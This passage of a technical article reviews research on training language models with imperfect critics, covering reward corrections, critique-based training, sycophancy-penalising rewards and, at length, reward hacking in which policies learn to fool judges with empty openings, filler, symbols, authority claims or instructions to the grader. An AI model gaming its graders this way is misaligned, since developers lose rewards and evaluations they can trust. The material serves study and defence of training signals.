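
Moya and colleagues therefore propose auditing some accepted outputs to check whether they are correct. The method uses the errors it finds to calculate a change in the weights that would make them less likely. It removes the part of this change that would alter the acceptance rate and adds the rest to the normal update, so that probability moves from accepted errors to correct outputs. They tested this on a half-billion-parameter language model that had to replace digits according to a rule, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a tempting wrong answer whose last two digits were right. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter. The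 task suited auditing, because the errors were common from the start and a program could identify them with certainty.

Occasional use of a perfect checker also helped Egashira and colleagues' models. When it was used on every tenth training step, models that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning.

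### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a and b can use the formula for the average reward to correct each reward, by subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a − b. With the earlier rates of 5 and 20 per cent, a pass becomes 1.27 and a fail becomes −0.07, and the average corrected reward is 0.4, the true share of correct outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of method a backward correction. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it, because subtracting one number from every reward in a group and dividing them all by another leaves the advantages unchanged. It also amplifies chance variation as a + b approaches 1.

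Cai and colleagues' alternative, the forward correction, reweights the terms of the update and needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers a rule has rejected. Both corrections beat uncorrected training on maths problems, and the forward one was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains with real checkers were modest, at 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on maths with a similar correction for reward models.

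These methods apply the same average error rates to every output, so they offer little protection against a pattern that the critic tends to accept. After the backward correction, summaries that say "some time ago" would receive (0.60 − 0.05)/0.75, or about 0.73, and honest attempts would receive 0.40. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

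### Hard verdicts and soft scores

A critic's verdict also has a probability, which can serve as a graded reward. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a model that judges a solution with a single "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" is used as the score, so the score reflects the model's confidence. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities as rewards in reinforcement learning.

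Suppose a weakness in the critic leads it to give "pass" a probability of 0.6 for summaries that say "some time ago". If the developer samples a verdict, each of these summaries has a 60 per cent chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0. Using 0.6 itself as the reward gives the same average without the randomness. Always taking the likelier verdict gives a reward of 1 every time, so the policy gains more from exploiting the weakness. Using the probability as the reward doesn't remove the weakness, since these summaries still get 0.6.

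GRPO's normalisation can also exaggerate tiny differences between soft scores. If seven outputs score 0.90 and one scores 0.92, the higher-scoring output gets an advantage of about 2.47, the same as it would get if it were the only one of the eight to pass under yes-or-no verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, all eight would probably pass, so the group would have no effect on the weights.

For a critic that writes a critique first, the probability of the final word depends on the critique it has just written, and another critique might have led to a different verdict. Estimating the critic's average judgement then requires several critiques of the same output. (Requiring them all to agree on a pass is stricter, and lowers the false-positive rate at the cost of more false negatives.)

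The evidence does not show that soft scores are generally better than yes-or-no ones. Su and colleagues report that soft rewards from a model scaled better than yes-or-no rewards from a rule, but that comparison changes the grader as well as the type of score. With a rule as the grader for both, the policy averaged 57.2 per cent on maths with yes-or-no rewards and 41.7 per cent with soft ones, which is below the untrained model's 43.4 per cent. But that soft reward measured how many words the answer shared with the reference, so we can infer little from this result about using a critic's confidence as the reward.

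Rubric scores are graded too. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) rewards the share of checklist items that an answer passes. The paper shows that if errors on the K items are independent, they add at most 1/(4K) to the reward's variance, compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. But an incomplete answer can earn a partial reward. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3 even though it fails the task as a whole. In the paper's experiments, checklist rewards from a language model raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points.

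Dash and colleagues also tried using the policy as its own grader, an arrangement similar to DeepSeek's. Each update then changes the grader too, so the network can raise its reward by grading more leniently. Without safeguards, the grader moved towards approving everything, and the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent by step 400. To prevent this, the researchers trained the grader on labelled examples alongside the policy and penalised it for approving items indiscriminately.

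## How a written critique can train the policy

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. If the critic passes a share q of the policy's outputs, the average verdict carries

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This comes to one bit when half the outputs pass, 0.54 when one in eight passes, and 0.08 when one in a hundred does. On very hard prompts, then, the policy learns little from each attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, propose text feedback as a middle way between such verdicts and complete demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. For the bridge summary, a critique can point to the wrong date and to the sentence in the article that contradicts it.

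Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, calculate how much a written critique could help in an idealised case. Suppose a solution has L steps, with S options at each step. With only a verdict on the whole solution, the policy may have to try S^L combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step each time, the policy can fix the steps one at a time, in about S × L tries. For five steps with ten options each, that is 50 tries instead of 100,000. The calculation assumes that the critique is right and that the policy acts on it.

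Their experiment with real critiques gave a less extreme result. After reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, a 7-billion-parameter model still failed 29 per cent of its training questions on all four attempts. When the researchers told it only that its answer was incorrect, 2.1 per cent of its revisions succeeded. Adding the correct final answer didn't help. With a step-by-step critique, 36.5 per cent succeeded, even though only 60 per cent of the critiques were valid.

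However, users usually want a good first answer, and there may be no critic available when the model is in use. The training methods below therefore try to put the critique's information into the policy's weights.

### Training on revisions

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques from a small model to train a larger one. In its method, On-Policy Critique Distillation, the policy answers a prompt, the small model critiques the answer, and the policy revises its answer after seeing the critique. The method keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and a rubric check finds the critique relevant and useful as guidance. Without the rubric check, a vague critique could pass whenever the policy ignored it and happened to revise correctly.

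The revision serves only to test the critique. For the training itself, the method goes back to the original answer and computes the policy's next-token probabilities at every position twice, with the critique in the prompt and without it. It then minimises

loss = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎))

where x is the prompt, f is the critique, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. Only the probabilities without the critique change. The result is a policy that behaves, without a critique, more as it would with one.

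In the bridge summary, a critique that questions the date should make the wrong year less likely where the year appears. The two sets of probabilities differ there, so the training signal is strong, but they barely differ where the critique has no bearing on the text. A verdict does not vary the signal from token to token in this way.

A 14-billion-parameter policy trained this way, with a critic about a quarter its size, raised its average score on IFEval from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent. On 121 held-out science questions from the GPQA benchmark, a smaller policy rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7 per cent, then fell to 39.3 by the end of training. Jin and colleagues did not train a policy on verdicts alone for comparison. Their first filter already checks whether answers are correct, and that check could have supplied a reward, so the critiques may not account for all of the improvement.

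Song and colleagues did make this comparison. In their version the policy learns to produce the revised answer itself when it sees only the original prompt. The advantage of a revision is

A = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

The baseline is the average reward of the first attempts, because the revisions may all earn the same reward. If two of eight first attempts are correct and critiques make all eight revisions correct, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75 over the first attempts' average of 0.25. A baseline averaged over the revisions would give each one an advantage of zero.

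The table shows the share of first answers that were correct after training. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the critiques. In the middle column, the policy also read critiques and revised its answers during training, but GRPO simply rewarded both attempts.

| Task | Verdicts only | Critiques and revisions under ordinary GRPO | Training towards revisions |
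|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO questions | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath questions | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% |

Showing the policy critiques during training did little to improve its first answers, except on Binary Matrix, unless the training objective also carried the revisions over to those answers. Carrying them over produced large gains on puzzles and modest gains on maths. Replacing the critiques with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct gave worse results, so the extra attempt alone does not explain the improvement. However, the critic was about thirty times the size of the policy, so some of the gain probably comes from knowledge in the larger model's critiques. A critic no stronger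 than the policy might not produce the same gain.

Critique-GRPO adds revisions to the group of outputs that GRPO compares, but only when every first attempt has failed and correct verdicts alone would therefore have no effect. Averaged over eight reasoning benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.1 per cent, against 42.7 for the best run trained on verdicts alone, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.3 against 64.5. With each critique replaced by a statement that the answer was incorrect, the scores were still 44.6 and 66.0, so the content of the critiques accounts for a little over half of each gain. The smaller model scored about 44 per cent until Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to revision tokens to which the policy assigned low probability.

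### Training on the text of the critique

The policy can also learn to write the critique. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) gave a model a question x and an often incorrect answer y, and trained it to reproduce GPT-4o's critique c of that answer by maximising log P(c | x, y). The trained model answers new questions without writing a critique first.

Three 7-billion-parameter models trained on 50,000 such examples scored 3.5 to 10.4 points higher on maths than the best versions of the same models trained to imitate answers. Wang and colleagues also compared one of their models with SimpleRL, an open project that trains the same base model by reinforcement learning on answer correctness. The Critique Fine-Tuning model averaged 50.2 per cent, compared with 48.9 and 50.9 for SimpleRL's two versions, and took 8 GPU-hours to train instead of 1,152. But the 8 GPU-hours exclude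 the computation GPT-4o needed to write the critiques, and one of the SimpleRL versions had no help from a stronger model.

Zhang and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they used Critique Fine-Tuning as a baseline. It averaged 34.8 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter model and 54.2 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter model, while GRPO averaged 41.2 and 63.8 per cent. They trained on only about 4,000 questions, and the smaller dataset may explain part of the difference. Even so, the two comparisons give little reason to expect critique text to replace verdicts.

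It may work better as an addition to them. In a second method, Song and colleagues kept the ordinary reward and subtracted a penalty for failing to predict the critic's text:

objective = reward − λ × critique-prediction loss

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. This raised first-answer accuracy on Knights and Knaves to 88.0 per cent, from 37.3 with verdicts alone, and on MATH500 to 56.7 from 52.6. Their analysis suggests why. If only 1 per cent of outputs succeed, the policy needs on the order of a hundred attempts to estimate reliably which way to move even one component of its weights. A critique gives it something to learn from every failed attempt.

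For agents, a written critique can explain a mistake at the step where it happened. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let small models attempt customer-service tasks and purchases in a simulated online shop. An expert model read every action and, for each mistake, wrote a critique and the action the agent should have taken. The researchers kept the mistaken action in the training context, added a message that it was wrong, and trained the agent to write the critique followed by the corrected action.

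Adding critiques beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of model and environment, by 8.4 points on average. When the mistake was kept in the context, training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone by 5.0 points. Learning only to explain mistakes therefore led to better actions, on average, than practising the right actions. The average depends heavily on one model in the shop environment, where the difference was 17.7 points.

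These comparisons involve no reward. The nearest exception is a single case in which Zeng and colleagues ran 300 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter agent. The run that started from the critique-trained model finished about 5 points ahead of the run that started from the untrained model, and needed about 60 steps to match that run's best score. However, the critique-trained agent had received extra training from an expert that could see the correct actions.

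### Rewarding individual steps

A critic could also judge and reward each step of a solution separately. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow each step of a maths solution with a short critique and a score of 1 or 0. The model also receives a reward when its score for the final answer is right, much as other systems reward a policy for assessing its own proof.

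The researchers then tried using the step scores as a reward for the reasoning. They collected the scores of all steps in a group of solutions, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. The extra advantage of step n is

Aₙ = Σ (sₘ − mean) / standard deviation, summed over the steps m that follow step n

and half of this is added to the usual advantage of each token in the step. The input is therefore a solution with a score on every step, and the output is a separate advantage for every step.

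Suppose 80 per cent of steps score 1, which makes the standard deviation 0.4. Each later step that the critique approves then adds 0.5 to the advantage, and each one it rejects subtracts 2. A step followed by several rejected steps gets a low advantage even if the final answer is correct. But because the formula adds up scores, forty approved steps count for more than ten, which could encourage padding. The model could also get a higher reward by grading itself leniently, as the policy trained by Dash and colleagues did.

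With this extra reward, the system solved an average of 49.6 per cent of problems on the first try, up from 48.4 per cent without it. The share solved at least once in eight tries fell from 67.6 to 67.1 per cent. The first-try improvement came mainly from the two smallest test sets, which have 30 and 83 problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that this version of the method brought no robust gain.

Inaccurate scores may be one reason that step rewards were not worthwhile. The critiques approved 85.1 per cent of the steps that GPT-5-mini labelled correct and 42.7 per cent of those it labelled wrong. Youden's index, which measures how much of the reward signal survives random errors in a verdict, is therefore 0.42. Because most steps are correct, about half of the steps the critiques rejected had nothing wrong with them. A better critic might make step rewards worthwhile, but this experiment used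 one small model and one training run.

### Rewarding the response to criticism

A policy that changes its answer whenever it is criticised will abandon correct answers too. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the policy answer a science question, receive a comment on its answer, and answer again. A judge marks both answers, and the reward depends on how the second compares with the first.

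| First answer | Second answer | ReCrit's name for the case | ReCrit reward | Reward for the final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 | 0 |

With I[…] equal to 1 when the case applies and 0 otherwise, the formula is

R = 1.0 · I[wrong → right] + 0.6 · I[right → right] − 1.0 · I[right → wrong] − 0.1 · I[wrong → wrong]

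A reward based only on the final answer gives the same score whether the policy abandons a correct answer or stays wrong throughout. ReCrit penalises abandoning a correct answer under pressure ten times as heavily as staying wrong, because the policy had the right answer in the first case, whereas staying wrong may only reflect the limits of its ability. The researchers also kept the penalty for staying wrong small because the policy made fewer corrections and abandoned more correct answers when they raised it to 0.4.

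Let p be the probability that the first answer to a two-option question is right. Under ReCrit's weights, switching instead of keeping the answer gains 1.1 if the first answer was wrong and loses 1.6 if it was right. Switching therefore raises the expected reward only when 1.1(1 − p) > 1.6p, or p is below about 0.41. If the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, the threshold would be 0.5, so ReCrit requires stronger evidence against the first answer to justify a switch.

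The weights give more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for being right both times, so a policy could increase its reward by learning to get its first answer wrong. ReCrit limits this by directing the update mainly at the second answer. In the experiments, first-answer accuracy changed little, falling by 1.3 points on average for a 4-billion-parameter model and rising by 1.3 for a 9-billion-parameter one.

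On three science benchmarks, the smaller model's average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2 to 51.5 per cent, while GRPO with a reward for the final answer reached 40.5 and Critique-GRPO 41.7. The larger model improved from 45.4 to 55.6. These figures include the effect of a separately trained module that settles the final answer, so the larger model's step-by-step results better isolate the effect of the reward. In those results, accuracy after criticism was 45.0 per cent with a reward for the final answer, and distinguishing the four cases raised it to 50.1.

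The module also complicates the claim that ReCrit reduces sycophancy. Without it, training reduced the share of questions on which the larger model abandoned a correct answer from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. When Xu and colleagues added the module, that share rose to 4.6 per cent, although corrections increased by more.

ReCrit also doesn't use what a critique says about an error. Its comments come from templates that challenge the answer, support it or ask for another check, and they contain no scientific content. The extra information in the reward comes from comparing two verdicts. The experiments therefore show that a policy can learn when to reconsider, but they don't test whether it can tell a sound critique from a false one.

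### What a false critique teaches

A written critique can teach the policy more than a verdict alone, but a wrong critique can also teach it more misinformation. Suppose a summary correctly says that the bridge opened in 1937, but the critic misreads the article and fails the summary. The false verdict makes the policy somewhat less likely to write that summary, without favouring any particular wrong year. If the critic also writes that the bridge opened in 1932, training towards a revision that follows the critique can teach the policy to write 1932, and training on the critique itself teaches it to explain that 1937 is a mistake.

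An independent check on the revision would catch the new date, but the same critic probably wouldn't, because it would compare the revision with its own misreading and approve it. Critique-GRPO is vulnerable to this problem when a model writes the critiques, because it takes the reward from the critique's conclusion. The filters in On-Policy Critique Distillation offer more protection, but a false critique can still pass the first filter if the policy ignores the critique and keeps its correct answer. The only remaining filter is the rubric check, which tests whether the critique is useful, a looser standard than whether each of its claims is true.

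Jin and colleagues measured the harm from misleading critiques without any training. They picked critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reused them on the policy's other answers. On GPQA, the policy solved 83.3 per cent of questions at least once in sixteen tries with these critiques, 83.8 per cent with no critique, and 90.4 per cent with ordinary critiques. On IFEval, the policy did much better with misleading critiques than with none, perhaps because a second attempt helps it follow instructions regardless of the critique's content.

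Training can also still work when some critiques are wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of the GPT-4o critiques used in Critique Fine-Tuning and found inaccuracies in about a fifth. Some called correct steps wrong, and others missed real errors. Training on GPT-4o's critiques still produced an average score of 57.1 per cent, compared with 50.4 for imitating GPT-4o's answers. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, the score fell to 52.0, still slightly above imitation.

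Giving the critic relevant information may matter more than giving it careful instructions. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the expert could see the reference actions and evaluation criteria for each task. When the expert couldn't see them, the agents' success rate on customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average, and two of the three agents did worse than agents trained only on corrected actions from the fully informed expert. Shortening the expert's detailed instructions lowered the success rate much less.

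## Empty answers that critics accept, and which of them a policy finds

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped answering questions. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the critic, a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, compared each output with a reference answer. During training, outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When tested on 5,000 new questions, the trained policy responded to 94 per cent of them with only the same two-word heading, of the kind that normally introduces a chain of reasoning. The rest of its outputs were similar opening phrases. The critic passed about 90 per cent of all these outputs.

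The run included the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, but at β = 0.01 it was too weak to prevent the collapse. The reference answers didn't prevent it either, even though an output with no answer cannot match a reference.

### How many critics pass an empty answer

To see whether other critics had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten strings as answers to every question in five test sets, three of maths and two of more general questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock opening phrases in various languages. None of them answers any question, so every pass is a false positive. The table also shows how well each critic agreed with human graders on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

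| Critic | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one test set | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| General-Verifier (trained critic) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
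| Su and colleagues' trained critic | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

High agreement with humans is weak evidence that a critic will reject empty answers. The critic from the collapsed run agreed with humans at a kappa of 0.88, yet it passed two thirds of the empty answers. A low average pass rate can also mislead, because a policy needs only one string that the critic accepts. General-Verifier passed fewer than 10 per cent of the empty answers overall, but on competition maths it passed one opening phrase 87 per cent of the time.

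The last two rows show the researchers' fix. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task without solving any of it. They labelled these truncated answers as failures and added them to 160,000 judgements that Su and colleagues had released. Two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on the combined data, called Master-RM, almost never accepted the ten strings, although none of those strings appeared among the truncated answers. Their agreement with humans stayed close to that of the critic trained without the extra failures, so the added data did not make them reject good answers much more often.

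The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Su and colleagues' critic, trained on the 160,000 judgements alone, already had an average false-positive rate of 1.1 per cent. Adding the truncated answers mainly reduced the highest remaining rates, the worst of which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent for the critic of the same size. These tests use fixed strings, so they don't show how well Master-RM would resist a policy that kept searching for new ones.

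### When the critic supplies the answer

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large critics pass empty answers because they solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter critic's average false-positive rate from 88 per cent to zero on school maths and from 79 to 3 per cent on harder maths. On a set of general reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62 to 50 per cent, so there must be other causes too.

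*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case in a system that trains a policy to propose research ideas. The policy received a research question taken from a published paper, and the critic decided whether the proposed idea matched the paper's abstract. The policy learned to write filler text in place of an idea. The critic, which was given both the question and the abstract, wrote the missing idea in its own reasoning, judged that it matched the abstract, and gave a reward of 1. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh.

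Salimi and colleagues discovered this by reading outputs that had earned a reward. They then redesigned the critic, trying more than fifty prompting strategies. To compare designs, they used 177 generated ideas that seven experts had labelled, including some from runs in which the policy had exploited the critic. A single call to the critic had a precision of 0.85, so 15 per cent of the ideas it passed were bad. In the final design, two copies of a model debate the match and a third gives the verdict. This design passed no bad ideas, but only 30 per cent of the good ones. The researchers accepted losing good ideas because they considered false positives the main cause of reward hacking.

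The precision of 1.00 may not hold on new ideas, because the set was small and the researchers had refined their designs on it. The reported scores imply that it contained about 56 good ideas and 121 bad ones. A critic that accepts 2 per cent of bad ideas would have about a 9 per cent chance of accepting none of the 121. The policy trained with the final critic did, however, produce real ideas. Experts rated them 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, against 2.83 for the untrained model's, though the trained policy could choose the best of ten attempts.

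### A more accurate critic that failed in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts with the opposite problem, a rule that is too strict. Rules that compared maths answers with a reference rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, for instance when the policy wrote 45° and the reference was π/4. The researchers therefore had a 1.5-billion-parameter critic recheck every answer that the rule rejected. With an untrained model as the critic, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3 per cent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 per cent with the rule alone.

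They then fine-tuned the critic. Among answers that the rule had rejected, it now recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49 per cent, and its precision rose from 68 to 73 per cent. To check the reward during reinforcement learning, they had GPT-4o regrade the policy's outputs on 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o served as a gold-standard judge, a more trusted assessor that has no influence on training. For about 450 iterations, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's. Then the training reward jumped and GPT-4o's fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of random characters.

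The best checkpoint from this run averaged 55.6 per cent, so most of the improvement seen with the untrained critic disappeared with the more accurate one. The two rewards also diverged on a second maths dataset, after about 400 steps, and on general science questions, after about 200. In the science run, the policy scored 35.9 per cent on GPQA after training, slightly below its 36.4 per cent before.

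Huang and colleagues then tested critics on 13 kinds of worthless answer, including meaningless symbols, claims of authority and instructions addressed to the grader. The fine-tuned critic accepted 18.8 per cent of them on average and the untrained one 12.3 per cent. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, because only the fine-tuned critic was given the question, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that including it can raise the false-positive rate. xVerify, another trained critic that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted only 0.4 per cent. In a training run with xVerify as the critic, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's never exceeded 0.004.

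In these tests, the untrained critic passed 24 per cent of the meaningless symbols, not far below the fine-tuned critic's 30 per cent, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was not strong enough to find it.

### Exposure

A false-positive rate describes only the critic. Gupta and Joshi point out that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach the output that triggers it. Whether it reaches that output depends partly on chance. In one experiment they cite, five of ten runs against a pass-or-fail critic collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that the policy had found on its own.

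Lyu and colleagues combine the two factors in a score that a developer can calculate before training. The exposure of a pattern is the number of rewarded outputs it should produce in each training step:

exposure = N × f × a

A pattern's exposure is N × f × a, where N is the number of outputs per step, f is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show the pattern, and a is the critic's false-positive rate for that pattern. Suppose 2 per cent of a policy's summaries consist only of an opening line such as "Here is a summary of the article", and the critic passes 60 per cent of these. With 256 outputs per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1. Another pattern, which the critic always passes but which appears in only one output in a thousand, has an exposure of about 0.26. Each reward makes a pattern more common, so the empty opening line should spread first, even though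 the critic passes a smaller share of the outputs that show it.

### Planting the loopholes

To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that wrote worthless answers often enough for the critic to reward some of them. But only 19 of the 174,760 outputs from their 1.5-billion-parameter policy showed any of the 14 patterns they were tracking, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the critic had accepted all of them.

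The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with worthless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each share. This varied each pattern's frequency while keeping the critic's false-positive rate for it fixed. They measured that rate on 471 problems and the policy's frequencies on 4,000 sampled outputs, and recorded every exposure score before reinforcement learning began.

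There were 36 main runs:

- 24 runs combined four critics, hard or easy maths problems, and the three versions of the policy.
- 9 runs used three further critics, on hard problems only.
- 3 control runs used a policy with no planted patterns.

Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 outputs per step. The critic supplied the only reward, while a rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. For each pattern, the evaluations tracked the share of outputs that showed the pattern and were wrong but still passed the critic. A pattern counted as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

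The policy exploited the critic in 12 runs, none of them control runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in 2. In 5 runs, it led on neither measure.

Those 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs, each with a newly fine-tuned policy, help with this. The researchers planted two patterns, together 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors ranked them differently. In one run, the policy claimed special expertise in 2.1 per cent of its outputs, and the critic passed 61 per cent of those claims. The policy asserted without any working that a proof existed in 0.6 per cent, and the critic passed 90 per cent of those assertions.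 The exposures were 3.3 and 1.4, and the claims of expertise took over at step 60. In all six runs, exposure correctly identified which pattern took over first.

False-positive rates are still informative when a developer doesn't know what the policy tends to write. Lyu and colleagues measured how well each score separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones, and found an AUC of 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. Most of the benefit of exposure is therefore in identifying which of several weaknesses the policy exploits first.

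Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step close to 281 divided by the exposure. The empty opening line, with an exposure of 3.1, would therefore take over at around step 90, with a 90 per cent range of about 50 to 165. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to take over in any run.

The experiment helps explain why the policy did not exploit the untrained critic in Huang and colleagues' study. Lyu and colleagues used the same two critics with the same starting policies. The fine-tuned critic passed two of the planted strings on 63 and 61 per cent of problems, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The untrained critic passed them on 13 and 37 per cent. Its highest exposure exceeded 1.92 in only one run, which was the only run in which the policy exploited it. The untrained critic in the earlier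 study may therefore have escaped exploitation because the policy rarely wrote the answers that this critic would wrongly accept.

### Hard problems and blocked patterns

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, where an accepted output gets a larger advantage. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to spread, although the critics passed worthless answers equally often on both. Exposure leaves this difference out. To include it, Lyu and colleagues calculate a pattern's expected advantage. If the critic passes a share q of all outputs, this is proportional to

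(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For the empty opening line, which passes 60 per cent of the time, this quantity is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.40, or 1.0, on hard problems, where the critic passes about 20 per cent of all outputs. On easy problems, where the critic passes about 64 per cent, the quantity is slightly negative, so training would discourage the line. Multiplying the quantity by f gives a score that had an AUC of 0.993, better than exposure, mainly because it correctly ranked the patterns that failed to spread on easy problems.

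Blocking the most dangerous pattern gave little protection. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the pattern that had previously come first. Another pattern took over, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other. In two more runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which was not the one the policy had exploited, and the same pattern came first as before. Exposure correctly predicted three of the four outcomes. The prediction failed on a pattern that the critic passed 30 per cent of the time. The critic was then passing 26 per cent of all outputs, so the policy had almost no advantage to learn from.

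### How far the result extends

All this evidence comes from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. The critics were small enough to share a GPU with the training run. Planting the patterns shows that their frequency matters, but it doesn't show how often a policy would write them by itself.

Policies in other studies found such patterns without planting, possibly because they had more opportunities. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 outputs per iteration, or about 3.7 million before the two rewards separated, while a whole run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800. The 1.92 threshold would probably have to be measured again for larger batches, because a larger batch collects more rewarded outputs but also averages the update over more of them.

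### An audit before training

The experiments suggest a check that takes little compute compared with a training run. A developer first submits a list of worthless answers to the critic, on several hundred problems and with the exact prompt the critic will use in training. The exact strings matter because one string's false-positive rate can differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for its kind. The developer then samples the starting policy on the training prompts, counts how often each pattern appears, and multiplies that frequency by the pattern's false-positive rate. Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples were about 5 per cent of the outputs in one run. If a pattern appears in none of them, its exposure is very likely below 0.2. The developer can use the critic's average pass rate on the same samples to tell whether a pattern would gain any advantage.

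Results varied widely between two models that the Qwen team released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one meaningless symbol on 84.7 per cent of problems, but almost none of the other strings on the list. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5 per cent of problems. Even with the highest frequencies measured in any planted policy, its exposure stayed below 0.17, and Lyu and colleagues saw no point in training against it.

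If a critic rejects every pattern on a list, this shows only that it resists those patterns. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to three already known to fool critics. The six they tried fooled GPT-4o up to 50 per cent of the time. Agents can also find weaknesses that have little in common with an empty answer. During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent trained with reinforcement learning put increasingly complicated code into the text it submitted, until the critic passed wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a general check on style. Persuasive wrong answers are even harder to list in advance.

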